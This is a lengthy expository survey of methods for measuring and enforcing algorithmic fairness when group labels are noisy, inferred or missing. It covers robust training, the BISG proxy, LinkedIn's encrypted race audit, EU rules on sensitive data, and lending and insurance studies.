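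Celis and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the resulting model fits the training data at least as well as the best model that truly meets the target, and that its true ratio falls short of the target by at most a small margin that the developer chooses. The probability depends on the amount of data, the error rates, the model's complexity and the number of positive decisions in each group.

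Their formula for this probability is extremely conservative. In one example, a simple linear model has ten features, the two groups have label error rates of 30% and 10%, and the permitted shortfall in the ratio is 0.15. If the people with positive decisions in each group make up at least 10% of the dataset, the formula gives no guarantee until the dataset has tens of billions of people, so the case for using the method on ordinary datasets depends on experiments.

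In one of these, Celis and colleagues divided the people in COMPAS into African-American, Caucasian and other, then changed 30% of the labels in the first group and 10% in each of the others. The ratio in this table compares the groups with the lowest and highest rates of positive predictions.

| Training method | Accuracy | Lowest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness target | 67% | 0.66 |
| Target of 0.9, errors ignored | 58% | 0.86 |
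| Target of 0.7, errors corrected | 66% | 0.73 |
| Target of 0.9, errors corrected | 55% | 0.91 |

The looser target improved the ratio with almost no loss of accuracy, but the stricter one made the model nearly useless. About 53% of the people in the training data had the more common outcome, so a model that predicted that outcome for everyone would be right about 53% of the time. On a census dataset, the strict target likewise reduced accuracy from 80% to 76%, which a model could match by predicting a low income for everybody.

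The true ratios may also be somewhat lower than those in the table. Celis and colleagues write that they scored the models on a noisy version of the test data, and random errors in group labels make groups look more alike.

### Preparing for the worst labels

A developer who doubts that the label errors are random can train against the most damaging errors possible. *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) offers two ways to do this.

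The first method needs only an upper limit on the share of wrong labels. Suppose that at most 10% of a group's labels are wrong and that a lender approves 80% of the people with that label. In the worst case, the lender approved everyone wrongly included in the group and rejected every member wrongly left out, so the group's true approval rate is 70%. The algorithm keeps adjusting the model until even this worst case meets the target. Formally, it guards against every population within a *total variation distance* of 0.1 from the inferred group, meaning any population formed by replacing up to 10% of the inferred group's members. Using the error rate as the distance assumes that the inferred group is the same size as the true one.

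The second method is less cautious because it uses more information about the errors. It takes the range that Kallus and colleagues calculate for auditors as a training target and adjusts the model until even the worst end of the range is acceptable. In the 10,000-person example, the range ran from −13.8 to 48.8 points. The site would have to change its model drastically to bring that whole range within five points of zero, and flagging nobody would be one sure way to do it.

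Wang and colleagues tested both methods on US census data, with three racial groups, and on credit card records from Taiwan, with three levels of education. They randomly changed between 10% and 50% of the group labels. On average, both methods met their fairness targets for the true groups at every level of noise. Ordinary training on the noisy labels missed the targets by wider margins as the noise grew.

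The protection reduced accuracy, especially with the first method. When the researchers trained on the true census groups instead, meeting the target raised the error rate only from 14.5% to 14.6%. Most of the accuracy loss in the robust methods therefore came from not knowing people's groups rather than from treating the groups alike. Wang and colleagues also prove that an idealized version of the second method comes close to the best possible solution, but that version is too slow to be practical, and the one they tested has no such guarantee.

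### A ceiling on the true gap

Bharti, Yi and Sulam, in *Estimating and Controlling for Equalized Odds via Sensitive Attribute Predictors*, calculate the largest true gap that could lie behind a measured one. They consider gaps in true and false positive rates, the two rates that equalized odds requires to match. If the predictor makes equally many mistakes in each direction, their result for true positive rates simplifies to

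largest true gap = measured gap + e × (1 ÷ r(A) + 1 ÷ r(B))

Here e is the share of all people whom the predictor wrongly labels A, which equals the share it wrongly labels B. r(A) is the share of all people who both have the label A and merit a positive decision, and r(B) is the corresponding share for label B.

Suppose that each label covers half the population and that half the people with each label merit a positive decision, so r(A) and r(B) are both 25%. The predictor is wrong about 2% of people, 1% in each direction. In the worst case, all these mistakes fall among people who merit a positive decision, and each group's true positive rate could be off by 4 points. A measured gap of 5 points could then be a true gap of 13. With a predictor that is wrong about 10% of people, the true gap could exceed the measured gap by 40 points instead of 8, and the ceiling is too high to be useful.

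A developer can reduce the largest possible true gap by changing the target model's decisions. If the group-label predictor makes more mistakes in one direction than the other, equalizing the measured rates does not minimize this worst case. Suppose that with equal measured rates the true gap could be anywhere from −4 to 12 points. Introducing a measured gap of the right size shifts this range to −8 to 8, which reduces the worst case from 12 points to 8. But if the true gap was zero before the shift, it is now −4.

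The researchers make this shift through post-processing, using a variant of the equalized odds method that randomly changes a finished model's decisions. They suggest training a model from scratch to meet the same goal as future work. The calculation also requires the predictor's errors to be small relative to the rates under study. That condition failed for false positive rates in one of their datasets, where the target model produced very few false positives.

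In a test on chest X-rays, the attribute predictor guessed patients' sex with an error rate of 2.3%. The method lowered the upper bound on the gap in true positive rates from about 10 points to 6, but an ordinary correction based on the inferred labels left a smaller true gap. Bharti and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that a developer without true labels could not have known it, whereas anyone can calculate the upper bound. That is a good answer for a hospital that has to guarantee a maximum gap, but less persuasive for one that wants the smallest actual gap, because lowering the worst case can make the actual case worse.

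### Accurate predictions in every group

Equal error rates are not always the right goal. Older women have a higher risk of breast cancer, and a screening model with the same false positive rate for every age group might miss more cancers among them. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues, 2025) therefore extends the idea of a ceiling to two standards for how well a model's predicted probabilities match actual outcomes in each group.

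Let f be the predicted probability, let Y be 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if not, and let g be 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else. A model is *multiaccurate* up to α if, for every group under consideration,

|average of g × (f − Y)| ≤ α

This means its predictions are not too high or too low on average for any of the groups. The groups may overlap, so women, Black patients and Black women can all be among them. *Multicalibration* is stricter because it applies the same test separately to the people at each predicted probability, and requires the average size of the errors to be at most α.

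Suppose a group makes up a quarter of all patients and every member has a 14% risk of a disease. If the model predicts 10% for all of them, its predictions are 4 points too low, and the multiaccuracy and multicalibration violations are both 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.01. If it predicts 5% for half of them and 23% for the other half, the errors cancel and the multiaccuracy violation is zero. The multicalibration violation is 0.25 × 0.09 = 0.0225, because every prediction is off by 9 points.

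For either standard, the researchers prove that

true violation ≤ violation measured with inferred labels + the smaller of e and √(e × m)

where e is now the share of all people whom the predictor puts on the wrong side of the group's boundary, and m is the target model's mean squared error. If e is 0.04 and m is 0.16, labeling errors add at most 0.04. If the target model is much more accurate, with m at 0.01, they add at most 0.02, since a model that is nearly always right cannot be badly wrong about a large group.

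To reduce the ceiling, the developer uses the inferred groups to adjust the finished model. For multiaccuracy, a linear regression adds a fixed correction to the predictions for each group. For multicalibration, an algorithm repeatedly finds the combination of group and predicted value where the errors are worst, and replaces that prediction with the average outcome there.

In tests with decision trees, this lowered the guaranteed limit on the multicalibration violation from 0.21 to 0.13 for predicting income, from 0.25 to 0.09 for predicting public health insurance, and from 0.42 to 0.13 for finding fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Two other models for the X-ray task started at 0.11 and 0.12, and further adjustment barely helped them.

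These limits guarantee less for smaller groups. Since g is zero for everyone outside the group, a violation cannot exceed the group's share of the population. A guarantee of 0.13 therefore holds for any group that makes up less than 13% of patients, however badly the model performs for them. For a group that makes up 26%, it permits predictions that are off by 50 points on average. A hospital worried about a small minority would need to divide the limit by the group's share of patients to see how large an average error it allows.

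### Training without any group labels

The methods described so far require an attribute predictor and some knowledge of its errors. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) use neither in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*. They start from the fact that training usually minimizes a model's average *loss*, a number that grows as predictions get worse. A group that supplies 10% of the data gets only 10% of the weight in that average, so the model can predict poorly for that group and still have a low average loss.

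The problem can also get worse over time. People who find a service inaccurate are more likely to leave, so the next version of the model has even less data about their group. In a simulation that began with two groups of equal size and accuracy, small random differences were enough to start this process. In most runs, one group's accuracy had begun to fall quickly by about the 300th round of retraining.

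Their solution relies on a simple fact. If a group makes up at least 20% of the data, its average loss cannot be higher than the average over the worst 20% of examples. By reducing the loss on the worst examples, a developer therefore limits the loss of every group of at least that size, without knowing who belongs to it. Hashimoto and colleagues use a smoother and more cautious version of this limit. For a given threshold η, their algorithm minimizes

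average of (loss − η)², counting only examples whose loss is above η

With a threshold of 1, an example with a loss of 0.8 contributes 0, one with a loss of 1.5 contributes 0.25, and one with a loss of 3 contributes 4. The developer can either choose the size of the smallest group to protect, which determines the best threshold, or tune the threshold directly. In the simulation, this method kept the smaller group's accuracy at about 80%.

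Hashimoto and colleagues also built autocomplete systems from 366,361 tweets, which the dialect model of Blodgett and colleagues had sorted into AAE and White-aligned English. They paid people to retype tweets using these systems, then asked how satisfied they were and whether they would keep using them. They used the answers to simulate how the user population would change. For the AAE tweets, median satisfaction rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share who would stay rose from 70% to 85%. Both figures fell slightly for the White-aligned tweets. But the researchers assigned people to dialects at random, so the people who retyped AAE tweets were not necessarily AAE speakers.

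A method that concentrates on the highest losses will also concentrate on mistakes in the data. If an annotator has marked a harmless post as toxic, a good model will predict that the post is harmless and incur a high loss. In *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020) try to avoid this by giving extra weight only to errors that form a recognizable pattern.

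They train two models in alternation. The learner makes the actual predictions. The second model, called the adversary, receives each person's features and true outcome and tries to locate regions where the learner has a high loss. It gives each example i a score s(i) between 0 and 1, and the example's weight in the learner's next round of training is

weight(i) = 1 + n × s(i) ÷ Σ s(j)

where n is the number of examples and the sum runs over all of them. If four examples have scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, their weights are 1.4, 1.4, 1.4 and 3.8. The adversary in their experiments is a simple linear model, so it cannot single out isolated mistakes. It can raise the weight of an example only by raising the weight of similar examples too.

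Lahoti and colleagues compared this with ordinary training and with Hashimoto and colleagues' method, which they tuned for the best overall performance. They removed race and sex from the training data and used them only to score the results. The scores below are AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

| Data | Group | Ordinary training | Highest losses | Adversary |
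|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | Worst-served | 0.867 | 0.869 | 0.881 |
| Census income | Smallest | 0.875 | 0.933 | 0.942 |
| Law school | Worst-served | 0.790 | 0.683 | 0.798 |
| Law school | Smallest | 0.824 | 0.729 | 0.832 |
| COMPAS | Worst-served | 0.674 | 0.616 | 0.658 |
| COMPAS | Smallest | 0.774 | 0.704 | 0.785 |

On the census data, the adversary did slightly better than a standard method that used everyone's group label and gave more weight to smaller groups. Lahoti and colleagues attribute this to the adversary giving more weight only to the group members who are hard to classify, rather than to the whole group. On COMPAS, the adversary left the worst-served group worse off than ordinary training did.

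They suggest that the COMPAS result was poor because the dataset's outcome labels are known to be unreliable and because the remaining features reveal little about race. A linear model could guess race from the features and outcome with 61% accuracy in COMPAS, compared with 90% in the census data and 94% in the law school data. The last two figures may overstate the difference, because when most people belong to one group, guessing that group for everyone can also give high accuracy. Even so, a method like this can help a group only to the extent that its members' errors have something in common besides group membership.

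### Groups made from the data

A third way to train without group labels is to create substitute groups, often called pseudo-groups. One approach clusters people with similar features. Another uses an algorithm to learn the partition, for example by searching for the split of the data that gives the largest difference in the current model's performance between groups. With either approach, a developer can then apply an ordinary debiasing method that requires definite groups.

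But a cluster is in effect an inferred label with an unknown confusion matrix. Suppose an algorithm divides the 10,000 users into two clusters of 5,000, with 1,200 of the 2,000 A users in the first and 800 in the second. A users then make up 24% of one cluster and 16% of the other. If cluster membership is unrelated to flagging within each true group, the gap in flagging rates between the clusters is only 8% as large as the gap between A and B. A site that kept the clusters within one point of each other could still have a gap of 12.5 points between A and B.

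A learned partition may do better if the model's errors separate A from B. It may also divide the data by something unrelated to either group, such as post length. The developer cannot tell which has happened without some true labels.

### Who gets the extra weight

All the methods without group labels assume that helping the people a model serves worst will help the protected group. This assumption can fail even when the protected group has the higher error rate. Suppose the site's 10,000 users each write one post. The moderation model misclassifies 400 of the 2,000 posts by A users, or 20%, and 1,100 of the 8,000 posts by B users, or about 14%. Nearly three-quarters of the misclassified posts are by B users because there are more B users. If the next round of training gives every misclassified post four times the normal weight, A users' share of the total weight rises only from 20% to 22%.

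Hashimoto and colleagues accept that the people their method protects may differ from the groups that have historically faced discrimination, so they consider it unsuitable for decisions about loans, criminality or admissions. In lower-stakes uses such as autocomplete, a defender can argue that badly served users deserve help whatever group they belong to. These methods can also help groups that nobody thought to record, including combinations such as older women with a particular accent.

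Wrong outcome labels are harder to deal with. When Lahoti and colleagues randomly flipped outcome labels in the census data, both methods got worse. They had set Hashimoto and colleagues' method to protect groups making up at least 20% of the data. It performed about as well as the adversary until more than 20% of the labels were wrong, and then its performance dropped sharply.

The adversary handles random labeling mistakes more easily than systematic ones, because random mistakes form no pattern. Suppose instead that annotators often mark harmless AAE posts as toxic because they misunderstand the dialect. A model that correctly treats these posts as harmless has a high loss on them, and the posts share a vocabulary that the adversary can detect. The adversary would increase their weight until the model learned to repeat the annotators' mistake. This would raise the false positive rate for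 AAE speakers, whom the method is meant to protect, even as the method's own measure of success improved.

Lahoti and colleagues also aim to make the worst-served group do as well as possible rather than to close gaps, so they are willing to let other groups improve even more. They compared the adversary with a method that uses true group labels to narrow gaps. That method reduced the difference in false positive rates between men and women to between 2 and 5 points across the three datasets. On the census data, however, its AUC for the worst-served group was 0.835, compared with 0.881 for the adversary. A company that has promised equal false positive rates would need to measure those rates, not just AUC, before choosing the adversary.

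Measuring whether these methods help takes group labels, which the methods were supposed to make unnecessary. The autocomplete study used inferred dialect labels to create its two test groups, and Lahoti and colleagues used the recorded race and sex of everyone in their test data. They acknowledge as a limitation that all methods of this kind are difficult to evaluate without such records. But checking a model takes far fewer labels than training one. A developer could train on millions of unlabeled examples, then ask a random sample of a few thousand people for their group and check whether results had improved for the worst-served group.

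## The case for asking people instead of inferring

A company that asks a few thousand users for their race to check a model could also ask everyone and stop guessing. The practical argument for this is that people can report their own race and gender more accurately than a model can infer them, so a company without labels should collect them with consent. The moral argument is that guessing someone's identity without permission wrongs them, even if the guess is right and is meant to help treat them fairly.

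For *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2020), Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues interviewed 38 practitioners who test models for bias. They came from 26 organizations, most of them technology companies. Nearly all described the lack of demographic data as a serious obstacle. Most companies knew their users' age and gender, but few outside hiring, healthcare and parts of finance knew their race, and few used inferred race in practice. One interviewee said their company would not infer race or sexual orientation without fully informed consent. Another, who worked on hiring software, was "deeply opposed" to inference. The interviewees build and audit models, so the study cannot show how common these objections are among the people the models classify.

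### Objections to guessing

An attribute predictor's mistakes may average out in an audit of 10,000 people, but each one still gives a person a false label. This is clearest with gender. A predictor that matches first names to birth records by sex cannot correctly label a nonbinary person, and it may mislabel a transgender woman whose account still has her old name. Papageorgiou (2024), in *Proxy Fairness under the European Data Protection Regulation and the AI Act*, connects this objection to autonomy, because treating race, religion or sexual orientation as something outsiders can predict takes away some of a person's control over how they define themselves.

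A predictor also has a fixed set of categories. BISG returns six, and Osoba, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* that it is unclear which of them people of Middle Eastern descent belong in. The US government added a category for them in 2024 and gave its agencies until March 2029 to adopt it.

Forms have categories too, so asking people does not remove this problem. One of Andrus and colleagues' interviewees complained of employment forms with six boxes for race and two for gender. Longer lists create smaller groups. With five attributes and four options for each, there are 1,024 combinations, and most would have too few people to measure. But someone filling in a form can at least choose the closest box, write in an answer or skip the question.

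Consent is a stronger reason to ask. People give a lender their address so it can contact them, and they may not know the lender can use it to estimate their race. Some interviewees thought that estimating only group totals, such as the percentage of women in a dataset, might ease this concern. BISG audits report only totals, but the analyst must first calculate probabilities for each person.

The last objection is that a company may reuse the predictor. A company that uses a model to identify Black users for an audit can also use it to help an advertiser exclude them. Deleting the labels afterwards does not prevent this, because the company can run the model again. The objection is stronger against a new predictor than against BISG, which anyone can run using public tables.

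Self-reported labels carry the same risk of reuse, and they are more accurate. Papageorgiou argues that a stored list of true labels may be easier to misuse than names and addresses because it requires no inference, and notes that governments have used population records to persecute racial and religious groups. A few of Andrus and colleagues' interviewees doubted that their own companies would use data collected for fairness tests only for that purpose. The risk of reuse is therefore a reason to control both kinds of data, and does not clearly favor asking.

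### Self-identified and perceived identity

Self-reports are the usual benchmark for inferred labels, but some discrimination depends on how a person appears to somebody else. Suppose 1,000 guests who identify as Black request homes on a rental site. Hosts perceive 800 of them as Black and accept 80% of those requests. They perceive the other 200 as White and accept 90%, the same rate as for guests who identify as White. Using self-reported race, the acceptance rate for Black guests is 82%, a gap of 8 percentage points. Using perceived race, the gap is 10 points, so self-reports understate how differently hosts treat people they see as Black and people they see as White.

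Airbnb uses perceived race for this reason. Its Project Lighthouse compares how often hosts accept guests of different perceived races. People outside the company judge each guest's apparent race from the first name and profile photo, which a host would also see. According to Osoba and colleagues, an outside organization also helps with the calculation, and Airbnb limits what the data can reveal in two ways. Under *k-anonymity*, each record must match at least k − 1 others. Under *p-sensitivity*, each set of matching records must include at least p different values of the sensitive attribute. Without the second rule, all the matching records might belong to Black guests, and anyone who knew that a guest was in the set would learn that guest's race.

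The right label for a discrimination audit depends on how the discrimination could happen. If a host, recruiter or landlord sees a name or photo, the audit needs perceived identity, and the raters should see the same information as the decision-maker. BISG, which uses addresses, is a poor substitute if the decision-maker never sees one. If a lending model uses only income and credit history, nobody's perception affects the decision, so the audit measures how members of each group fare, and self-identified race is the better label. A hiring process in which a model screens applications and a manager interviews the finalists may need both labels.

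A perceived label makes no claim about who someone is, so it avoids the objection about false identities, but the objection about consent remains. Andrus and colleagues interviewed someone who had faced this problem at a company where perceived race was the right measure but guessing every user's race risked a public backlash.

### What EU law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to "special categories" of personal data, including data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, religion or health. Companies may process these data only under listed exceptions, such as explicit consent. Gender and age are not special categories, so a company that infers gender from first names faces looser rules, despite objections that this can misgender people.

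The AI Act adds an exception that does not depend on consent. It was originally in Article 10(5) and covered only providers of high-risk systems, meaning companies that develop AI for uses such as hiring, education or policing. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced it with Article 4a, which has been in force since July 27, 2026. A provider of a high-risk system may process special categories of data to the extent "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias, if it meets six conditions:

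- Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be effective.
- Technical limits on reuse and state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymization, protect the data.
- Only authorized people have access, under strict and documented controls.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
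- The provider's records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

These conditions carry over from Article 10(5). The main change is that Article 4a also covers organizations that use high-risk systems, as well as providers and users of all other AI systems and models. For this wider group, the suspected bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The article permits them to look for such bias but does not require it. A social network could probably now rely on Article 4a to test a moderation model, which Article 10(5) would not have covered. The ban on access by other parties could hinder designs like Airbnb's, in which outsiders handle the data.

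A company can't avoid the EU's rules on sensitive data by inferring people's ethnicity instead of asking for it. Papageorgiou concludes that inferred ethnicity is sensitive data however inaccurate the predictor is, because EU law treats opinions and assessments about a person as personal data even when they are wrong. Surnames and postcodes can also become sensitive if a company uses them to infer ethnicity, since the EU's Court of Justice has extended the protection to data that reveal such information indirectly. An estimate made only for a whole group, with no link to individuals, might fall outside the rules.

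There is an additional legal limit on inferring race from photographs. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, includes a ban on systems that categorize individuals by biometric data to infer their race. The ban exempts the labeling of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, such as image collections.

Whether the law favors asking or inferring depends on the meaning of "strictly necessary", a phrase that Papageorgiou analyzed in Article 10(5) and that Article 4a keeps. A company must check whether a less intrusive method would work about as well and be reasonable to use. Inference processes more data about each person and gives them less control, but a stored list of true labels may be easier to misuse. True labels are usually more effective, except when the audit concerns perceived identity. Inference is cheaper, and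 the law does not require anything impossible or prohibitively expensive. However, Papageorgiou argues that unethical methods, such as inferring sexual orientation from faces, should fail the test. Papageorgiou therefore endorses neither method in general, and companies must justify their choice case by case.

Digital-rights groups oppose the wider exception. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position of nine organizations including Amnesty International and Access Now, warns that it could make sensitive data a normal part of AI development. The groups consider pseudonymization weak protection because AI tools can increasingly identify the person behind a pseudonym. They also argue that regulators will find it harder to notice misuse in systems outside the high-risk class, because those systems are exempt from most of the Act's other requirements.

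In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities asked for strict necessity, a clearly limited scope and robust safeguards, according to the National Law Review. The final article requires strict necessity from everyone, but it now covers every kind of AI system. That makes the groups' concern about oversight hard to dismiss, because each company is the first to judge whether it needs the data.

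### LinkedIn's encrypted audit

LinkedIn combines asking with inferring. About 6% of its US members have reported their race in a voluntary survey, too few for most audits, so the company also uses BISG. It divides the work between a testing team, which handles race data, and a product team, which holds the results of the model under test. Osoba and colleagues describe the process:

1. The testing team adds noise to the self-reports. It keeps each answer with a probability of 94.7% and otherwise replaces it with one of the other five categories at random.
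2. It runs BISG on surnames and zip codes and combines the results with the noisy self-reports. It then lowers any probability above 82.5% by a small random amount, because near-certain values could reveal who had answered the survey.
3. Each member ID goes through two rounds of encryption, one with each team's key. The result is the same whichever key comes first, so the testing team can match records without seeing the product team's IDs. The testing team also encrypts the race probabilities and deletes its readable copy, and the product team encrypts the model's results.
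4. The testing team joins the two sets of records, deletes the encrypted IDs and decrypts the race probabilities. It now has probabilities without names, next to results it cannot read.
5. The encryption on the results allows the testing team to add them together and multiply them by known numbers. For each racial group, it calculates the sum of results weighted by probability and the sum of the probabilities, then multiplies both by the same secret random number.
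6. The product team decrypts the two sums and divides the first by the second, which cancels the random number.

Suppose three members have probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 of being Black, and the model gives a positive result to the first and third. The probabilities of those two add up to 1.0, and all three add up to 1.5. If the secret number is 7, the product team sees these sums multiplied by 7, as 7 and 10.5, and divides them to get a rate of 66.7% without learning any member's race probabilities.

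This design addresses the fear of reuse well, because neither team ever holds a readable record that combines a member's identity, race and results, and LinkedIn deletes the individual data after each audit. It addresses consent less well, because LinkedIn estimates race probabilities even for members who ignored the survey and did not agree to share their race. The added noise is also modest, and Osoba and colleagues rely on the other safeguards for most of the protection.

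Encryption does not make the estimates more accurate. The rate in step 6 comes from the weighted estimator and has the errors described earlier. Osoba and colleagues warn that this estimator will shrink the estimated gaps between groups if many members have surnames and addresses that are not typical of any one group.

LinkedIn found no statistically significant racial disparity in either of the two ranking systems it reported on, but its test is lenient because it reports a disparity only if the groups' confidence intervals do not overlap. Two independent groups with rates of 10% and 12%, each with a margin of error of 1.2 points, would pass because their intervals overlap. But the 2-point difference has a margin of error of only 1.7 points, so testing it directly would show that it is significant. The intervals also do not account for error in BISG itself.

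### The people who do not answer

The main difficulty with asking is that many people don't answer, and those who do may not be representative. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024), an earlier account of LinkedIn's system, notes that different types of members have different reasons for answering or ignoring the survey. Osoba and colleagues report that respondents "measurably and systematically differ" from other members. An interviewee in finance told Andrus and colleagues that so few people answered the company's optional survey that the company used it only to check inferred labels. A social media company asked users whether they would share more about themselves to make search results more diverse. They mostly refused, and wanted to know what the company would stop showing them if they agreed.

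A low response rate doesn't necessarily bias the measured gap. If 10% of group A and 40% of group B answer, the measured rates are still right on average, as long as the outcome doesn't affect who answers within each group. But in the 10,000-person moderation example, if flagged users in both groups are half as likely to answer as other users, the measured gap is 12.4 points instead of the true 20.

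Missing labels can also affect debiasing. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) tests whether they change which debiasing method an audit recommends. The study used four tasks from US census survey data, such as predicting income or employment. Each audit compared ordinary training with four debiasing methods and chose one by a fixed rule. Tomar then hid some or all of the race and sex labels from the methods and repeated the choice. The experiment covered 560 combinations of task, data split and random seed, along with ten patterns of missing labels and four selection rules.

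The recommendation changed in 37.3% of these 22,400 comparisons. To measure ordinary audit noise, Tomar reran audits with every label present but a different random seed, and the recommendation changed in 53.8% of those comparisons.

| Labels available to the methods | Recommendation changed |
|---|---|
| 80%, at random | 20.1% |
| 10%, at random | 42.2% |
| 10% in one majority group, 2.5% in the others | 44.6% |
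| None | 60.2% |
| All, with a different random seed | 53.8% |

The figure for no labels is misleadingly high because it counts some changes between methods that produce identical models. Without labels, two of the debiasing methods produce the same model as ordinary training, and the selection rule breaks ties alphabetically. Counting identical models once lowers the figure to 43.7%.

Hiding labels therefore changed the recommendation less often than rerunning the whole audit did. But an audit whose recommendation changes more than half the time when rerun is a poor guide even with complete labels. The two figures are also not directly comparable, because the reruns used different samples of people, while the tests with missing labels kept the sample fixed. Most importantly, Tomar hid labels only from the debiasing methods and used everyone's true labels to evaluate the results and choose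 between methods. A company that relies on a survey lacks nonrespondents' labels at every stage. The study doesn't test whether a gap measured only among respondents is accurate.

Defenders of asking reply that a company can check whether flagged users answered less often than others, because it knows the model's decisions even for people who did not answer. In the moderation example, it would find that flagged users answered half as often and could count each flagged respondent twice, which restores the rates of 30% and 10%. But this fails if flagged A users are more reluctant to answer than flagged B users, a difference the company cannot see. LinkedIn tried a related adjustment using only self-reports. The adjustment usually got the direction of the bias right but not the size, and LinkedIn would have had to recalibrate it for every system, so the company chose BISG.

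A company can also try to persuade more people to answer. One healthcare interviewee compared sharing demographic data to donating blood, and another suggested that outside auditors could require companies to make enforceable public promises to use the data only for fairness work. Andrus and colleagues want the people whose data is collected to have a say in what a company collects and how it uses the data. They do not recommend simply making collection easier, and they urge companies to decide first what they will do about any bias they find. One healthcare organization learned from its model that patients who spoke English as a second language had worse predicted outcomes from sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Its staff traced part of the problem to a lack of Spanish-language information about the infection, which they could not have done without a record of patients' languages.

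## Do prediction errors follow the outcome, and does a more accurate predictor help?

The first question dividing the camps is whether label errors are related to the outcome. Self-reports from even a small share of people can help answer it. Using inferred labels as they are, or correcting them with a confusion matrix alone, is fairly safe only if the errors are unrelated to the outcome. Researchers can check this only in data that include both self-reported race and an outcome, mainly voter files, mortgage applications and pandemic loan records.

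### Car insurance in North Carolina

Xin and colleagues assigned each of 1.85 million licensed drivers in North Carolina's voter file, who had all reported their race to the state, the average monthly car-insurance premium that a comparison website listed for their zip code, age group and sex. The listed premiums assumed that everyone had a clean driving record, good credit, basic coverage and a 2017 Honda Accord. Premiums in these data can therefore differ by race only because of differences in zip code, age group or sex.

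The researchers then labeled each voter with the most probable group under BIFSG. The labels were right for 81% of all voters but only 65% of Black voters. Most of the other Black voters were labeled White. Of the voters labeled Black, 74% were Black and 22% were White.

The table shows how much more each group paid per month than White voters. For the middle column, the researchers replaced each voter's premium with the average for that voter's self-reported group, then compared the inferred groups. Everyone in a self-reported group then has the same premium, so label errors within that group cannot be related to premiums. The column shows the gap an auditor would measure if errors only mixed the groups.

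| Group | Self-reported race | Mixing alone | Inferred race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |
| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |
| Other | $2.53 | $1.33 | $2.93 |

If the label errors had only mixed the groups together, they would have shrunk the estimated gap for Black voters by 36%. The estimate was instead 29% too large, because the errors were related to premiums. For Hispanic voters, the same kind of relationship offset most of the shrinkage, so the estimate was nearly right by luck. An auditor who assumed the errors were unrelated to premiums and inverted the confusion matrix would have estimated the gap for Black voters at about $5.20, almost twice the true figure.

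Prediction errors are related to premiums because both vary with geography. BIFSG tends to predict whichever group is common locally. In the average zip code, it labeled 541 fewer people Black than there were Black voters. This undercount shrank by about 22 for every 100 Black voters an area had beyond its statewide share. Premiums for Black voters were also higher in heavily Black areas. Compared with the Black voters it mislabels, those BIFSG labels correctly therefore tend to live where insurance costs more.

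After adjusting for age, sex and each area's income, poverty and unemployment, the estimated gap for Black voters was still 31% too high with inferred race, at $2.27 compared with $1.74 with self-reported race. For the other groups, the two adjusted estimates differed by less than six cents.

The study probably exaggerates how much geography matters in a real audit, since actual premiums also depend on driving records and credit. It also tested only definite labels. Counting people fractionally might have worked much better here, because BIFSG uses the zip code, which is the main reason these premiums differ by race.

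### Why lending studies disagree

During the dispute over the CFPB's car-lending cases, the American Financial Services Association, a trade group for consumer lenders, commissioned a study from the consulting firm Charles River Associates. The study, *Fair Lending* (Baines and Courchane, 2014), tested BISG on mortgage data, where race is known, and concluded that it overstates racial gaps. According to Auto Remarketing's *New AFSA Study Refutes CFPB Allegations*, an 80% cut-off correctly identified African Americans less than 25% of the time, compared with 39% in the CFPB's own sample. Using the probabilities directly also overstated the gaps.

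Car lenders stood to benefit from that result, but an economist at a federal bank regulator reached a similar one. Zhang (2018), *Assessing Fair Lending Risks Using Race/Ethnicity Proxies*, compared BISG with simpler methods on mortgages and found that BISG predicted reported race best. Zhang recommended assigning each borrower to the most probable group, which gave more accurate estimates of pricing gaps than the practices then in use. Xin and colleagues still cite this study, along with Baines and Courchane's, as evidence that BISG tends to overestimate gaps.

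In *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors*, Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2023) found the opposite in small-business lending. They studied about 12,000 applicants to Lendio, an online loan marketplace, between 2017 and 2019. Lendio did not record race, so the researchers matched applicants to LinkedIn photographs, used an image classifier to label each person Black or non-Black, and reviewed the results by hand. With these labels, lenders approved 8.5% of applications from non-Black applicants and 6.2% from Black applicants, a gap of 2.3 percentage points. With BISG labels, the gap was 1.3 points.

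The approval rates behind these figures show how the errors worked:

| | BISG label Black | BISG label non-Black |
|---|---|---|
| Black in photograph | 5.6% | 6.7% |
| Non-Black in photograph | 8.7% | 8.5% |

Among Black applicants, BISG's errors did follow the outcome. Lenders less often approved the Black applicants BISG identified than those it missed, which by itself would widen the measured approval gap. But a little under half of the applicants BISG labeled Black were not Black according to their photographs, and lenders approved them about as often as other non-Black applicants. Including them in the Black group had the larger effect, so the measured gap shrank.

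Much of the disagreement between the studies comes from how each one turned probabilities into groups. Greenwald and colleagues assigned labels at random, giving an applicant with a 30% BISG probability of being Black a 30% chance of that label. Over many applicants, this method gives the same rates as the weighted estimator, which tends to understate gaps of this kind. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* treats the Lendio result as an example of this bias. Definite labels are more likely to exaggerate gaps, as Chen and colleagues showed when they set out to explain the overestimates in the two mortgage studies.

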